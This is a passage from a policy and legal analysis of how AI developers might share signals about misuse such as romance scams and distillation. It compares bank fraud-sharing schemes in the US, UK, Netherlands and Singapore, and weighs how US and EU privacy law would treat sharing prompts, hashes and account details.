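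In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced new guidance confirming that banks may share information about suspected fraud. Its examples include internet addresses, security-camera footage, several accounts with the same identifying details, and logins from places far apart. AI developers would call most of these behaviour or account signals. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, a bank can send a warning without first tracing any laundered money, even if it has no reason to think the recipient has dealt with the suspect. The only kind of document it may never share is a suspicious activity report, the confidential form in which a bank tells the government about a possible crime.

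FinCEN measures the scheme by counting the suspicious activity reports that mention it. The figures below come from its *314(b) Participation and Reporting*, *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

| Year | Registered institutions | Institutions whose reports mentioned 314(b) | Reports that mentioned 314(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
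| 2020 (calendar year) | Over 7,000 | 1,523 | 17,384 |
| 2023 (fiscal year) | 7,790 | 1,300 | Over 26,400 |
| 2024 (fiscal year) | Over 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 |
| 2025 (fiscal year) | Over 7,200 | Over 1,690 | Over 65,480 |

Suspicious activity reports mentioning 314(b) more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but they were still only about 1.4% of the 4.8 million filed in 2025. Fewer than a quarter of the registered institutions mentioned it. Actual use may be higher, because a bank can use shared information without saying so in its report. But FinCEN counts reports from both the bank that asked and the bank that answered, so one exchange can add two reports to the total.

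None of these figures shows how often the suspicion was right. FinCEN has a few examples of the scheme helping. Investigators nominated for its 2021 awards had used eight reports that mentioned 314(b), and all eight indicated that another institution's answer had helped the bank's investigation. But this is a small sample, and it comes from cases good enough to be nominated for an award.

A bank that receives a question has no duty to answer it. Berkovic, in *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, calls this the scheme's central weakness, because banks that get no replies stop asking. He also points out that government examiners could criticise a bank for taking part badly but were reluctant to criticise one for staying out. He was writing for Sphinx, which sells software to automate this work, so he has an interest in calling the manual version inadequate. Still, a voluntary scheme for AI developers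 could easily have both problems. If one developer asked another about a suspicious payment card and heard nothing for a month, its staff would probably not ask again.

FinCEN's new guidance may not reassure every bank. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that guidance is not binding in the way a law is (*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). An industry group was still asking for a clearer safe harbour after FinCEN published the guidance.

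A wrongly suspected customer can do very little. The US regulation (eCFR) also protects a bank from liability if it doesn't tell a customer it has named them, so the customer may lose an account without learning that another bank's suspicion was the cause. Of the four schemes, this one would be the easiest for AI developers to copy, but also the worst for innocent users.

### Cifas in the United Kingdom

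Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a shared fraud database for banks, insurers, phone companies, retailers and public bodies. Its members file entries, known as markers, and search the database when someone applies for a product or they review an existing customer. They share the data under ordinary data protection law, relying mainly on their legitimate interest in preventing fraud. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also lets public bodies disclose information to organisations the government has approved for the purpose, including Cifas.

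Before filing a marker for fraud, a member must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or other financial crime. It must also have clear and relevant evidence that it could confidently take to the police. This standard is much higher than 314(b)'s, and it needs to be, because every member that searches for the person can see the marker, which can stay on file for six years.

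Cifas reported that its members filed over 421,000 cases in 2024. More than half concerned identity fraud, where the person named is often the victim. Cifas therefore has separate categories for people who commit fraud and people who have been impersonated. AI developers would need to make the same distinction for people whose payment cards were stolen.

Someone with a marker can ask Cifas for a copy of their record. To dispute the marker, they complain first to the company that filed it, then to Cifas. If the company is a financial firm, they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free and can order the firm to remove the marker.

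Many of these disputes are about money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. In a typical case, a fraud victim's money arrives in a student's account and leaves the same day. The student says that a friend borrowed the card, or that the money seemed to be payment for a real job. The ombudsman looks for evidence that the customer knowingly took part in something dishonest. It has upheld many markers, but has ordered banks to remove others where they had shown only that the money passed through the account. By then the person may have spent months without a normal bank account, because other banks saw the marker and turned them away.

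Cifas tells members not to refuse someone automatically because of a marker. The complaints suggest that a marker can still be enough to exclude someone, as critics of a common database for chatbots would expect. But the ombudsman's decisions show that an outsider can examine an entry and get it removed, which nobody can easily do with a hash in GIFCT's database. The decisions can't show how many markers are wrong, since they cover only people who found out about a marker and took a complaint to the ombudsman.

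### The Dutch tax authority's blacklist

Some of the best-documented harm from a list of suspected fraudsters comes from the Dutch tax authority, which until 2020 kept a database of fraud signals that its staff could consult when they dealt with someone. The Dutch data protection authority found that the database had held details of about 270,000 people, some of them children. Many had done nothing wrong. Some entries were out of date, and the tax authority had not corrected entries for people its own inquiries had cleared.

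Being on the list prevented some people from getting a payment plan for their tax debts, and most of them did not know why. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million.

AI developers would not necessarily repeat all of the tax authority's mistakes, because it has powers that no chatbot company has and its staff had also used nationality and appearance to judge the risk of fraud. But any shared list could end up with stale entries. An employee adds a name while a case is open, the case closes, and nobody is responsible for removing the name. An expiry date on each entry would prevent much of this, because the entry would disappear unless someone renewed it.

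### COSMIC in Singapore

COSMIC is a database that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, launched with six large banks in April 2024. It covers three risks in commercial banking: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and payments that help spread weapons of mass destruction. Sharing was voluntary at launch, according to MAS (2024). The Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 lets the banks share information through COSMIC despite their duty of confidentiality. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* describes safeguards for legitimate customers.

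The law sets thresholds for sharing. One odd payment is not enough. A customer must show several "red flags" that together suggest serious financial crime, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* explains, and the proposal also required the bank to ask the customer for an explanation. MAS designed three kinds of message:

- A bank can ask another bank about a customer who shows enough red flags.
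- It can send a warning without being asked if the signs are more serious.
- It can put the customer on a watchlist that all the participating banks see, if the signs are more serious still and it has decided to end the relationship.

Under COSMIC, a bank needs more evidence to share a customer's name when more people will see it. A bank that receives information through COSMIC also shouldn't drop a customer solely because of it. Customers have a chance to explain themselves before the bank shares anything, which the other schemes rarely offer.

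The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering, reports results from COSMIC's first year in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). COSMIC led the banks to file 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, involving over 1.6 billion Singapore dollars (about US$1.2 billion), and to close 1,152 accounts. Sharing directly exposed two suspicious networks, and further checks by MAS and the banks found several more.

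The figures FATF reports are better than FinCEN's because they measure the results of sharing. But closing an account doesn't prove that the customer was a criminal, and FATF doesn't report how many customers later turned out to be innocent.

FATF also describes how much banks achieved by improving their own detection. MAS had pushed Singapore's main retail banks and its digital banks to make better use of data analysis. This work led them to end relationships with 318 customers in the second quarter of 2022 and 2,676 in the same quarter of 2024. The later figure is more than double the number of accounts closed through COSMIC in a year. The two programmes cover different customers and crimes, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that an AI developer with a limited budget should probably improve its own classifier before paying for a shared database, although a bank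 analysing only its own data would not detect a network spread thinly across six banks.

MAS plans to add more banks and more kinds of crime within two years. According to Fintech News Singapore, it will have to weigh this against "undue de-risking", in which banks drop legitimate customers who seem too risky to keep. MAS had also planned to make some sharing compulsory after the first phase, The Edge Singapore reported. Compulsion would stop questions from going unanswered, but it could encourage banks to report weak suspicions to protect themselves. FATF already suspects that some of Singapore's lower-risk financial firms may be filing reports for this reason.

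Singapore is also starting to connect banks with other industries. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a National Scams List through which the police and companies exchange data. In trials, banks used it to find scam accounts that no victim had reported. The government has proposed a law that would support similar sharing with phone companies, cryptocurrency firms and online services. The law might eventually cover chatbots, depending on how it defines an online service.

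### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and Volksbank) set up a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for money laundering across their combined payments. The banks sent it their business customers' transactions, pseudonymised by replacing names with codes. TMNL searched for suspicious patterns that ran through several banks and alerted the banks concerned, which could then identify their own customers and investigate.

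This is close to what supporters of wide sharing want for AI developers. No bank had to suspect anyone first, so TMNL could find a group whose activity looked normal at each bank, just as the scammers' activity looks normal to A and B. But for the same reason, nearly everyone in the data was innocent.

The banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) before the law was settled. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) reported that the banks expected the Netherlands to amend its money-laundering law to allow collective monitoring. The government proposed a bill that would have let banks share details of all transactions and lifted a ban on outsourcing the monitoring, according to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*. The central bank, two ministries and the tax investigators supported TMNL, but the Dutch data protection authority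 warned that the plan amounted to mass surveillance. A commentator in PrivacyWeb's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* objected that banks would be doing detective work that belongs to the state.

The EU then adopted a regulation that did not allow TMNL to continue in its existing form. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* described the problem in early 2024. That July the banks decided to wind TMNL down (O'Donoghue 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*), and they said they would look for a model that fitted the new law. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) counts TMNL among the initiatives that failed, but the banks closed it because of the law, so its closure is little evidence of whether joint monitoring works.

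Article 75 of the EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows a narrower kind of partnership. Banks may share information about customers who present a higher risk of money laundering, or whose risk they can't judge without more information, but may not pool everyone's payments. They must assess the effect on privacy and tell their supervisors before they start, and the supervisors check the arrangement with the data protection authorities. A bank must assess the information it receives itself and can't drop a customer based only on what another bank shared. If software produced the information, people must have overseen the process.

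TMNL failed despite having official support and using pseudonymised data, which is a warning to AI developers that want to build a shared system before getting legal permission. Customers whom TMNL wrongly flagged also had few options, because they could use the bank's complaints process and their data protection rights only if they somehow learned of the alert.

### How cyber-security centres share

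Companies defending against hackers mostly exchange technical details rather than customers' names. Many do so through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership organisation for one industry, such as banking, health care or electricity. A member that suffers an attack sends the centre the attacker's internet addresses, malicious files and methods. The centre's analysts check and explain the information, remove the victim's name if asked, and warn the other members.

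Members label each warning with a colour that sets how widely it may be shared. Red warnings are only for direct recipients, amber for their organisations and sometimes their clients, green for the wider security community, and clear for anyone. C could use similar labels to let A and B search for the scammers' email addresses without passing them to anyone else. The labels depend on trust, since nothing technical stops a recipient from forwarding a red warning.

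The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing system lets computers exchange hostile addresses and file hashes without waiting for analysts. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that use it. The system is free, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

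The quality of the indicators was a problem even when more organisations took part. Earlier reports by the inspector general found that many lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. For example, a security team that receives an internet address without a date or an explanation has to guess whether to block it. AI developers could easily build an exchange that shares many signals quickly, but speed and volume don't keep members interested.

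### The proposed AI centre and OpenAI's anti-scam membership

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still recommend setting it up, so it was probably not running when they wrote. It is unclear whether it has opened since.

The AI-ISAC might not cover most harmful conversations even if it opens. Under the Action Plan, it would share information about AI security threats among critical industries such as energy and finance. Banerjee and Aarne want it to connect leading AI developers with national security agencies, because they worry about enemies secretly tampering with a model. A warning about romance scammers would fit neither purpose well.

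In December 2025 the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit whose partners include governments, phone companies and technology firms, announced OpenAI as a foundation member. OpenAI is to contribute to research, sit on an advisory board and work with other industries. Will McCants, who leads its investigations, spoke of sharing "insights". The announcement doesn't mention sending or receiving account names, payment details or suspicious web addresses, so the membership appears to be for advice and research. A separate network, the Global Signal Exchange, collects scam reports for other organisations to use, but joining the alliance does not by itself connect a member to that network.

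### What AI developers could copy from banks

AI developers could adopt the banks' rules without copying their databases. The table applies four of those rules to C's warning about the thirty scam accounts.

| Rule modelled on | What C would need before naming the accounts | What A and B could do with the names |
|---|---|---|
| 314(b) | A suspicion of fraud | Search for the accounts and decide whether to keep them, with no duty to reply |
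| Cifas | Evidence that C could confidently take to the police | See the entries for years, and ask C about the evidence |
| COSMIC | Several red flags, and usually an explanation from the customer | Review their own customers, but not ban them on C's word alone |
| Article 75 | Reason to think these particular customers are high-risk, and a scheme that supervisors have checked | Assess the information themselves before acting |

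C could meet any of the first three tests. The payment requests it found would probably persuade both the police and another developer. A single angry message about a former employer would fail the Cifas and COSMIC tests, so these tests would exclude many of the worrying individuals whose inclusion makes a shared list dangerous.

Asking for an explanation is harder to copy. A trading company can show its bank an invoice, but a scammer who gets a question from C will move to another chatbot the same day. C could share immediately when it has strong evidence against an organised group, and otherwise give the user a few days to appeal before sharing. This would delay some useful warnings, but it would also prevent a novelist's mistaken ban from spreading to other companies before anyone had read the appeal.

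The biggest difference between banks and AI companies is that banks know who their customers are. Singapore's banks check a national identity record or a passport, which a rejected customer can't easily replace. A chatbot account may be tied only to an email address, which anyone can change in two minutes. The same list of names would therefore catch fewer offenders at an AI company than at a bank. It could also implicate more innocent people, because a shared computer, a stolen card or a borrowed account can link a flag to the wrong person.

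Developers could fix this by checking everyone's identity documents, but then nobody could ask a private question without giving a name. Payment cards are a reasonable compromise for paid accounts, since a bank has already identified the cardholder. They don't help with free accounts, and C would still have to find out whether the card was stolen.

Banks are also subject to outside oversight. MAS can inspect a bank's records and use COSMIC to look for networks itself, and a British customer can take a complaint to an ombudsman who sees the bank's evidence. Few AI users have anyone comparable to turn to. Developers could pay for an independent reviewer with access to the evidence and the power to remove an entry everywhere. They would have to agree in advance to follow the reviewer's decisions, because recommendations alone would do little for someone already banned by several companies.

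## Whether privacy law permits the sharing

Banks can warn one another about customers because lawmakers wrote rules for it. AI developers have no such rules, so C's warning about the scammers would have to comply with general privacy law. American and European law lead to nearly opposite results. In the United States, C can probably give A and B the scammers' email addresses, but showing them the scammers' requests may break the law. In the European Union, C could share a request fairly safely after removing the personal details, but the email addresses would be the hardest thing to share.

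### The Stored Communications Act

The main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind. According to Lawfare, it sorts data into the content of communications, six types of information that identify a user, and everything else, which most people call metadata. For C, the payment requests are content, the email addresses and payment cards identify users, and the accounts' twelve-hour shift is metadata.

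The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) sets out what a provider may choose to disclose, which depends on both the data and the recipient.

| Recipient | Content | Other records about a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer | Only under an exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of C's own rights or property | Allowed |
| The police or another American authority | Only under an exception, such as an emergency that threatens death or serious injury | Only under an exception, such as the same kind of emergency |

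C can therefore send the scammers' email addresses to a competitor more freely than to the police. This difference affects who could join a forum. CNAS wants the National Security Agency to tell developers what it knows about distillers, and the Act doesn't stop the agency from doing so. But if the agency could also read the developers' database, C could no longer rely on the looser rule for private recipients.

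None of the exceptions for content covers a warning to another company about a dangerous person. If a user threatens to shoot someone, the emergency exception allows a developer to show the messages to the police, but not to another chatbot company. That exception also covers only American authorities, which may be why Anthropic went to the FBI about the man in South Korea.

### Protecting the provider's rights or property

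To share the scammers' actual requests, C would probably rely on the exception for disclosures "necessarily incident" to protecting its rights or property. The exception fits distillation fairly well, because the model belongs to the developer and comparing a distiller's prompts with another company's records may be the only way to see the whole campaign.

The exception fits a romance scam less well, because the victims suffer most of the harm. C could argue that the scammers broke its terms, wasted its staff's time and damaged its reputation. But almost any misuse does that, so accepting this argument would leave little of the ban on sharing content. The exception also covers only disclosures that protect the company making them. C would have to explain how telling B helps C, perhaps because B could reply with new addresses that the group also uses on C's service.

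CNAS calls the Act's application to industry-wide sharing unsettled. It wants the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to confirm that existing exceptions cover "noncontent" signals of distillation, meaning account details, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. Developers hardly need that confirmation for the first three, since the Act already lets them give such records to private companies. They need it much more for hashed prompts, but a court could still rule that those are content despite the guidance.

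Relying on users' consent would be simpler. C could state in its terms that it may share flagged prompts with other developers to stop fraud, and all users, including the scammers, would accept those terms when they signed up. But courts don't always accept consent to a clause that people had no reason to notice, so C would have to explain the practice prominently. That might discourage some people from confiding in its chatbot.

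### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act applies to services that let people send or receive electronic communications and to services that store or process data for the public. Most of the lawyers who have written about chatbots think that chatbots fit at least one of these descriptions. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that prompts and answers are both content. Pfefferkorn points out that for over 20 years courts have readily treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication, although only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also counted the words people type into search engines as content.

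The US government seems to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Stored Communications Act when applying for a warrant to get a user's data from OpenAI. Pfefferkorn concedes that this is weak evidence because the agent may have copied the wording from an older application about email.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* suggests that chatbots may be both kinds of service, since they transmit messages and keep a history of them. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers at a 2026 privacy conference thought the Act probably covered many chatbots. But they acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are technical and out of date.

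The California Court of Appeal has already read the Act more narrowly, in *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024). A man accused of murdering his brother wanted the brother's posts and messages from Snap and Meta, hoping to show that the brother was violent. The companies refused, citing the Act. The court decided that the Act did not protect the material, because both companies could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. It ordered them to give the material to the trial judge, who would decide what the defendant could see.

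Many AI developers also use conversations for their own purposes, such as training models. If other courts followed the California judges, these developers could share prompts without having to comply with this Act. A cloud provider that promises never to use its customers' prompts would probably still have to comply, so companies with weaker privacy promises would be freer to share.

The digital-rights group EFF warns that the ruling would let providers disclose users' messages to any other corporation, and it has asked the California Supreme Court to overturn it. The court agreed to review the case in September 2024, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court will address discoverability of Facebook posts in criminal cases* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists it as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, also wants the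 Act to cover companies that can read their customers' messages. Because privacy campaigners and large companies both oppose the ruling, a developer would be unwise to rely on it to build a database.

### Whether a hashed prompt is content

The law defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. CNAS's view that a hashed prompt falls outside this definition is reasonable at first sight, because nobody can read a hash, and a company that has never seen the prompt usually learns nothing from its hash.

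But C would send the hash to B only to let B check whether the same words appeared on both services. If B finds a match, it knows exactly what C's user wrote. A judge could easily conclude that C had told B the substance of the message in code. That argument would be weaker if B had no match, and weaker still if the companies used a secret key so that B couldn't test guesses.

An embedding is harder to defend than an ordinary hash, because attackers can often reconstruct the words. Similarity hashes fall somewhere between the two.

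Congress passed a specific provision that lets the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children give companies hashes of reported child-abuse images. It has passed nothing similar for prompts, so platforms' long experience of sharing such hashes doesn't settle whether privacy law lets AI developers share signals of harmful conversations.

### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act allows

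None of these doubts apply if a signal qualifies as a "cyber threat indicator" under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies share such indicators for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the Stored Communications Act, even when the recipient is a government agency. The 2015 Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and includes an antitrust exemption.

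A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system or the data on it. It can be a method of defeating a security control, a weakness in software or a sign of hostile scanning. The Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. Congress wrote these definitions with hacking in mind, and they fit some kinds of chatbot misuse better than others.

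| What a developer wants to share | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that make an AI agent leak its user's files | Yes | Someone is attacking data on a computer system |
| A prompt that gets a model to write malware for use against a hospital | Probably | It describes a threat to the hospital's computers |
| A jailbreak that gets instructions for making a pathogen | Doubtful | It defeats a safeguard, but the safeguard protects people, not a computer system |
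| A distiller's prompts | Disputed | The distiller takes valuable answers, but mostly by using the service as a customer would |
| The scammers' payment requests | Probably not | They deceive a person and attack no computer |

CNAS thinks that signals of distillation don't fit neatly into the law's existing definitions, because distillers abuse a commercial service without using malware or breaking into a network. Michael Daniel, who runs an information-sharing group for security companies called the Cyber Threat Alliance, is more optimistic. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he also wants Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. Maldonado argues in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial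 AI Distillation* that existing law gives the government and the targeted companies no systematic way to share intelligence. A cautious company lawyer would probably agree with CNAS.

Before sharing information, a company that relies on the Act must remove, by hand or with software, any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In the hospital example, the developer could keep the attacker's email address but would have to delete the name of a nurse whose password the attacker had tried to steal. This is a sensible rule for any exchange, but it protects only people the sender recognises as bystanders. If the developer had wrongly identified someone as the attacker, it could still share that person's address.

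The recipient must also obey any lawful limits the sender sets on further sharing, so the colour labels that security centres use could have legal force when a company shares an indicator under the Act.

### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its original authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through temporary spending bills. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the Act has lapsed a handful of times in the past two years, and that a House spending bill, which would fund the government until 19 March 2027, includes another extension.

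The delay is mostly political. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, has refused a long renewal unless it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressuring platforms over speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a longer renewal looks more likely than it did.

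Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in how existing members share, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting. AI developers would be new to this sharing. If they built a database that relied on the Act, they would need a way to switch off part of it whenever the Act lapsed.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would extend the 2015 Act through fiscal 2035, as Mollenkamp explains in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The 2015 Act still wouldn't cover the romance scam unless Congress also changed its definitions.

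### What developers have promised their users

C's privacy policy may forbid sharing that a statute allows. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and its staff don't accept that hashing makes personal data anonymous. BetterHelp, a counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook for advertising, agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle the agency's case. If C promised to share only anonymous data and then sent hashed addresses to A and B, it would risk a similar complaint because the promise would be false, even though preventing fraud is a much better purpose than advertising.

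C could change its policy, but in 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen their privacy terms retroactively without properly telling users. C would face less legal risk if it announced the change and applied it only to later conversations.

Contracts with business customers can be stricter than public policies. Amazon's promise not to share prompts with the companies that made the models would bind it even if every statute allowed the sharing. State privacy laws are less of an obstacle, because many make exceptions for detecting fraud and other illegal activity.

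### Legitimate interests in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general rule that lets a company give customer records to private parties. It covers all personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, whether a message, an email address or a network address. It applies to companies that handle data through an office in the EU or offer services to people there, so it could apply if the scammers work from an EU country.

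C can freely describe the scammers' short-story trick, because the description isn't about any particular person. To share their email addresses, C needs a legal basis. It can't realistically ask scammers for consent, so it would rely on "legitimate interests", which has a three-part test.

1. *The interest.* C needs a lawful reason for sharing, which can be its own or someone else's. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a company cannot in principle rely on a general interest in helping the police fight crime, because this is unrelated to its business. C should therefore rely on keeping fraud off the three services.
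2. *Necessity.* C must not share more than it needs to. A regulator could ask why C sent B a readable list when private set intersection would have revealed only the customers they had in common.
3. *The balance.* The interest must outweigh the effect on the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect and what would happen to them if C were wrong.

Sharing the thirty accounts would probably pass the test. C has sixty requests that direct money to one bank account, the victims stand to lose their savings, and few fraudsters can reasonably expect a company to keep their fraud secret. Sharing the account of a man who wrote one furious message about a former employer would probably not pass. The evidence against him is weak, he may have thought of the chatbot as a diary, and three companies could close his accounts. Because the test can permit one account signal and forbid another,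 it is hard to run a database without someone reviewing each entry.

B must also normally tell people within a month when it obtains their data from another company. It can delay if telling them would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data, for example by warning the scammers during its investigation. But B could hardly rely on that exception for a customer it had investigated and cleared, which makes these rules better for innocent users than the American banking scheme.

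### Health, crime and automatic bans

Companies need more than a legitimate interest to share some kinds of data. The GDPR generally prohibits them from handling information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. B's logs of a romance scam contain a lot of this information, because victims tell the fake engineer about their illnesses and marriages. No exception clearly allows B to pass those messages to C to fight fraud, so B would have to remove the sensitive details or share something else.

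A separate rule covers information about criminal offences, and it may be the biggest obstacle to sharing account signals. A company can process such data only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Putting an email address, which is ordinary personal data, on a list headed "romance scammers" may turn it into data about an offence. Countries differ on how strong a suspicion must be before the rule applies.

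A private list can be lawful. Dutch banks run a warning register of suspected fraudsters under a protocol that the Dutch data protection authority has approved. AI developers could seek similar approval, but they might have to do so country by country, and some national laws may not provide for it. A simpler option would be an EU law like the one that will let banks share information about high-risk customers.

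The GDPR also restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes without real human involvement. Losing a chatbot account may not be serious enough for most people, though it could be for someone who depends on it for work. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the rule to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, finding that the human review had been little more than symbolic.

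C might not avoid this rule by leaving the bans to B. In another 2023 case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice decided that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, if C's classifier automatically produced warnings and B almost always banned the people named in them, C could be responsible for an automated decision that B carried out. Lantern's requirement that people review signals at both companies would greatly reduce this risk, provided the reviewers reach their own conclusions.

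### EDPS v SRB and the hashed email address

Developers might hope to avoid most of these duties by replacing names and addresses with codes. The leading case on this is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. It concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the SRB asked its former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB gave each comment a code, sent some of the coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the list linking codes to names to itself. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

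The court made three points that matter here:

- A comment that expresses its author's opinion is information about the author.
- Pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. It is not personal for Deloitte if Deloitte can't undo the coding and can't identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information.
- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because the SRB itself could identify them.

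The ruling applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data as the GDPR does.

This helps C less than it first appears to. If C sends B only hashed email addresses, B receives codes, as Deloitte did, but B also has a list of customers to compare them with, which Deloitte lacked. Comparing the two is the kind of cross-checking that the court described, and it is the reason C sends the codes.

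Suppose C sends B 30 hashed addresses, and four belong to B's customers. Those four are personal data for B, but the other 26 may not be if B has no realistic way to identify their owners. B can't tell which are which until it has compared them all, so it needs a legal basis before it starts. All 30 are personal data for C, which holds the originals, so C needs a legal basis for sending them and must have told its users that it might share their data with other developers.

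The same reasoning applies to a hashed prompt. If B keeps its customers' conversations, it can trace a match to an account. A prompt can also reveal its writer's opinions or worries, so it is hard to argue that the prompt isn't about the writer.

Private set intersection would improve C's legal position for the 26 addresses, because B couldn't test guesses in private. It wouldn't change the position for the other four. The method is useful mainly because it helps C pass the necessity part of the legitimate-interests test.

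A central organisation that stores the hashes and has no chatbot users of its own seems closer to Deloitte's position, but the hashes may still be personal data for it. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that data can also be indirectly personal for a company that supplies it to others who can identify the people concerned, as the organisation does when it passes hashes to chatbot companies.

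### Pseudonymisation guidelines and the Digital Omnibus

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, before the ruling. The draft treats pseudonymised data as personal if anyone could reasonably combine it with the information needed to identify someone, even if different organisations hold them. This is stricter than the court's approach, and the board sought further views after the ruling. The difference could matter a great deal to a database operator but matters little to B, which can identify its own customers under either approach.

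In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the regulators urged lawmakers to reject this change, arguing that it went further than the court's rulings and would weaken protection. The existing definition applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

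The proposed wording would clearly help a central operator with no users, but not a developer that compares the entries with its own accounts, since that developer can identify the people whose accounts match. The Digital Omnibus therefore probably wouldn't make a shared list of hashed addresses anonymous for such a developer.

### Sending signals out of the EU

If C's European office sends the scammers' addresses to A and B in the United States, it also needs permission to send personal data abroad. American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework can receive the data without further approval. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the challenger appealed. Otherwise, companies can use standard contracts that the European Commission has approved, after checking that the recipient's country protects the data adequately in practice.

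These rules are manageable for a few large American developers, but they would make a worldwide database much harder to run. A European developer would struggle to justify sending a list of suspects to a company in a country where the authorities can demand the data without effective limits. Members could keep European entries in the EU and let others query them, but returning a match to a member abroad would still send personal data out of the EU.

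### What C could share under present law

The table assumes that C sends its signals only to other private companies, that its privacy policy allows the sharing, and that no government agency can read the database. "Barred" means C would probably need a new law or an official approval that AI developers do not have.

| Signal from C | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Technique: the short-story trick, in C's own words | Permitted | Permitted |
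| Content: a readable payment request | Uncertain. C needs consent or another exception, unless the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover it. | Permitted if nobody can identify a person from it; barred in most cases if it reveals an identifiable person's health or sex life |
| Content: a hashed payment request | Uncertain, because a court may treat the hash as content | Uncertain. A match is personal data for B, so both companies need a legal basis. |
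| Behaviour: the size, timing and opening dates of the group of accounts | Permitted | Permitted if the pattern can't identify anyone; uncertain if it includes individual network addresses |
| Account: email addresses and cards, with strong evidence of organised fraud | Permitted | Uncertain, and barred where national law doesn't authorise private lists of suspected offenders |
| Account: the email address of one person who wrote something worrying | Permitted, even on weak evidence | Barred in most cases |

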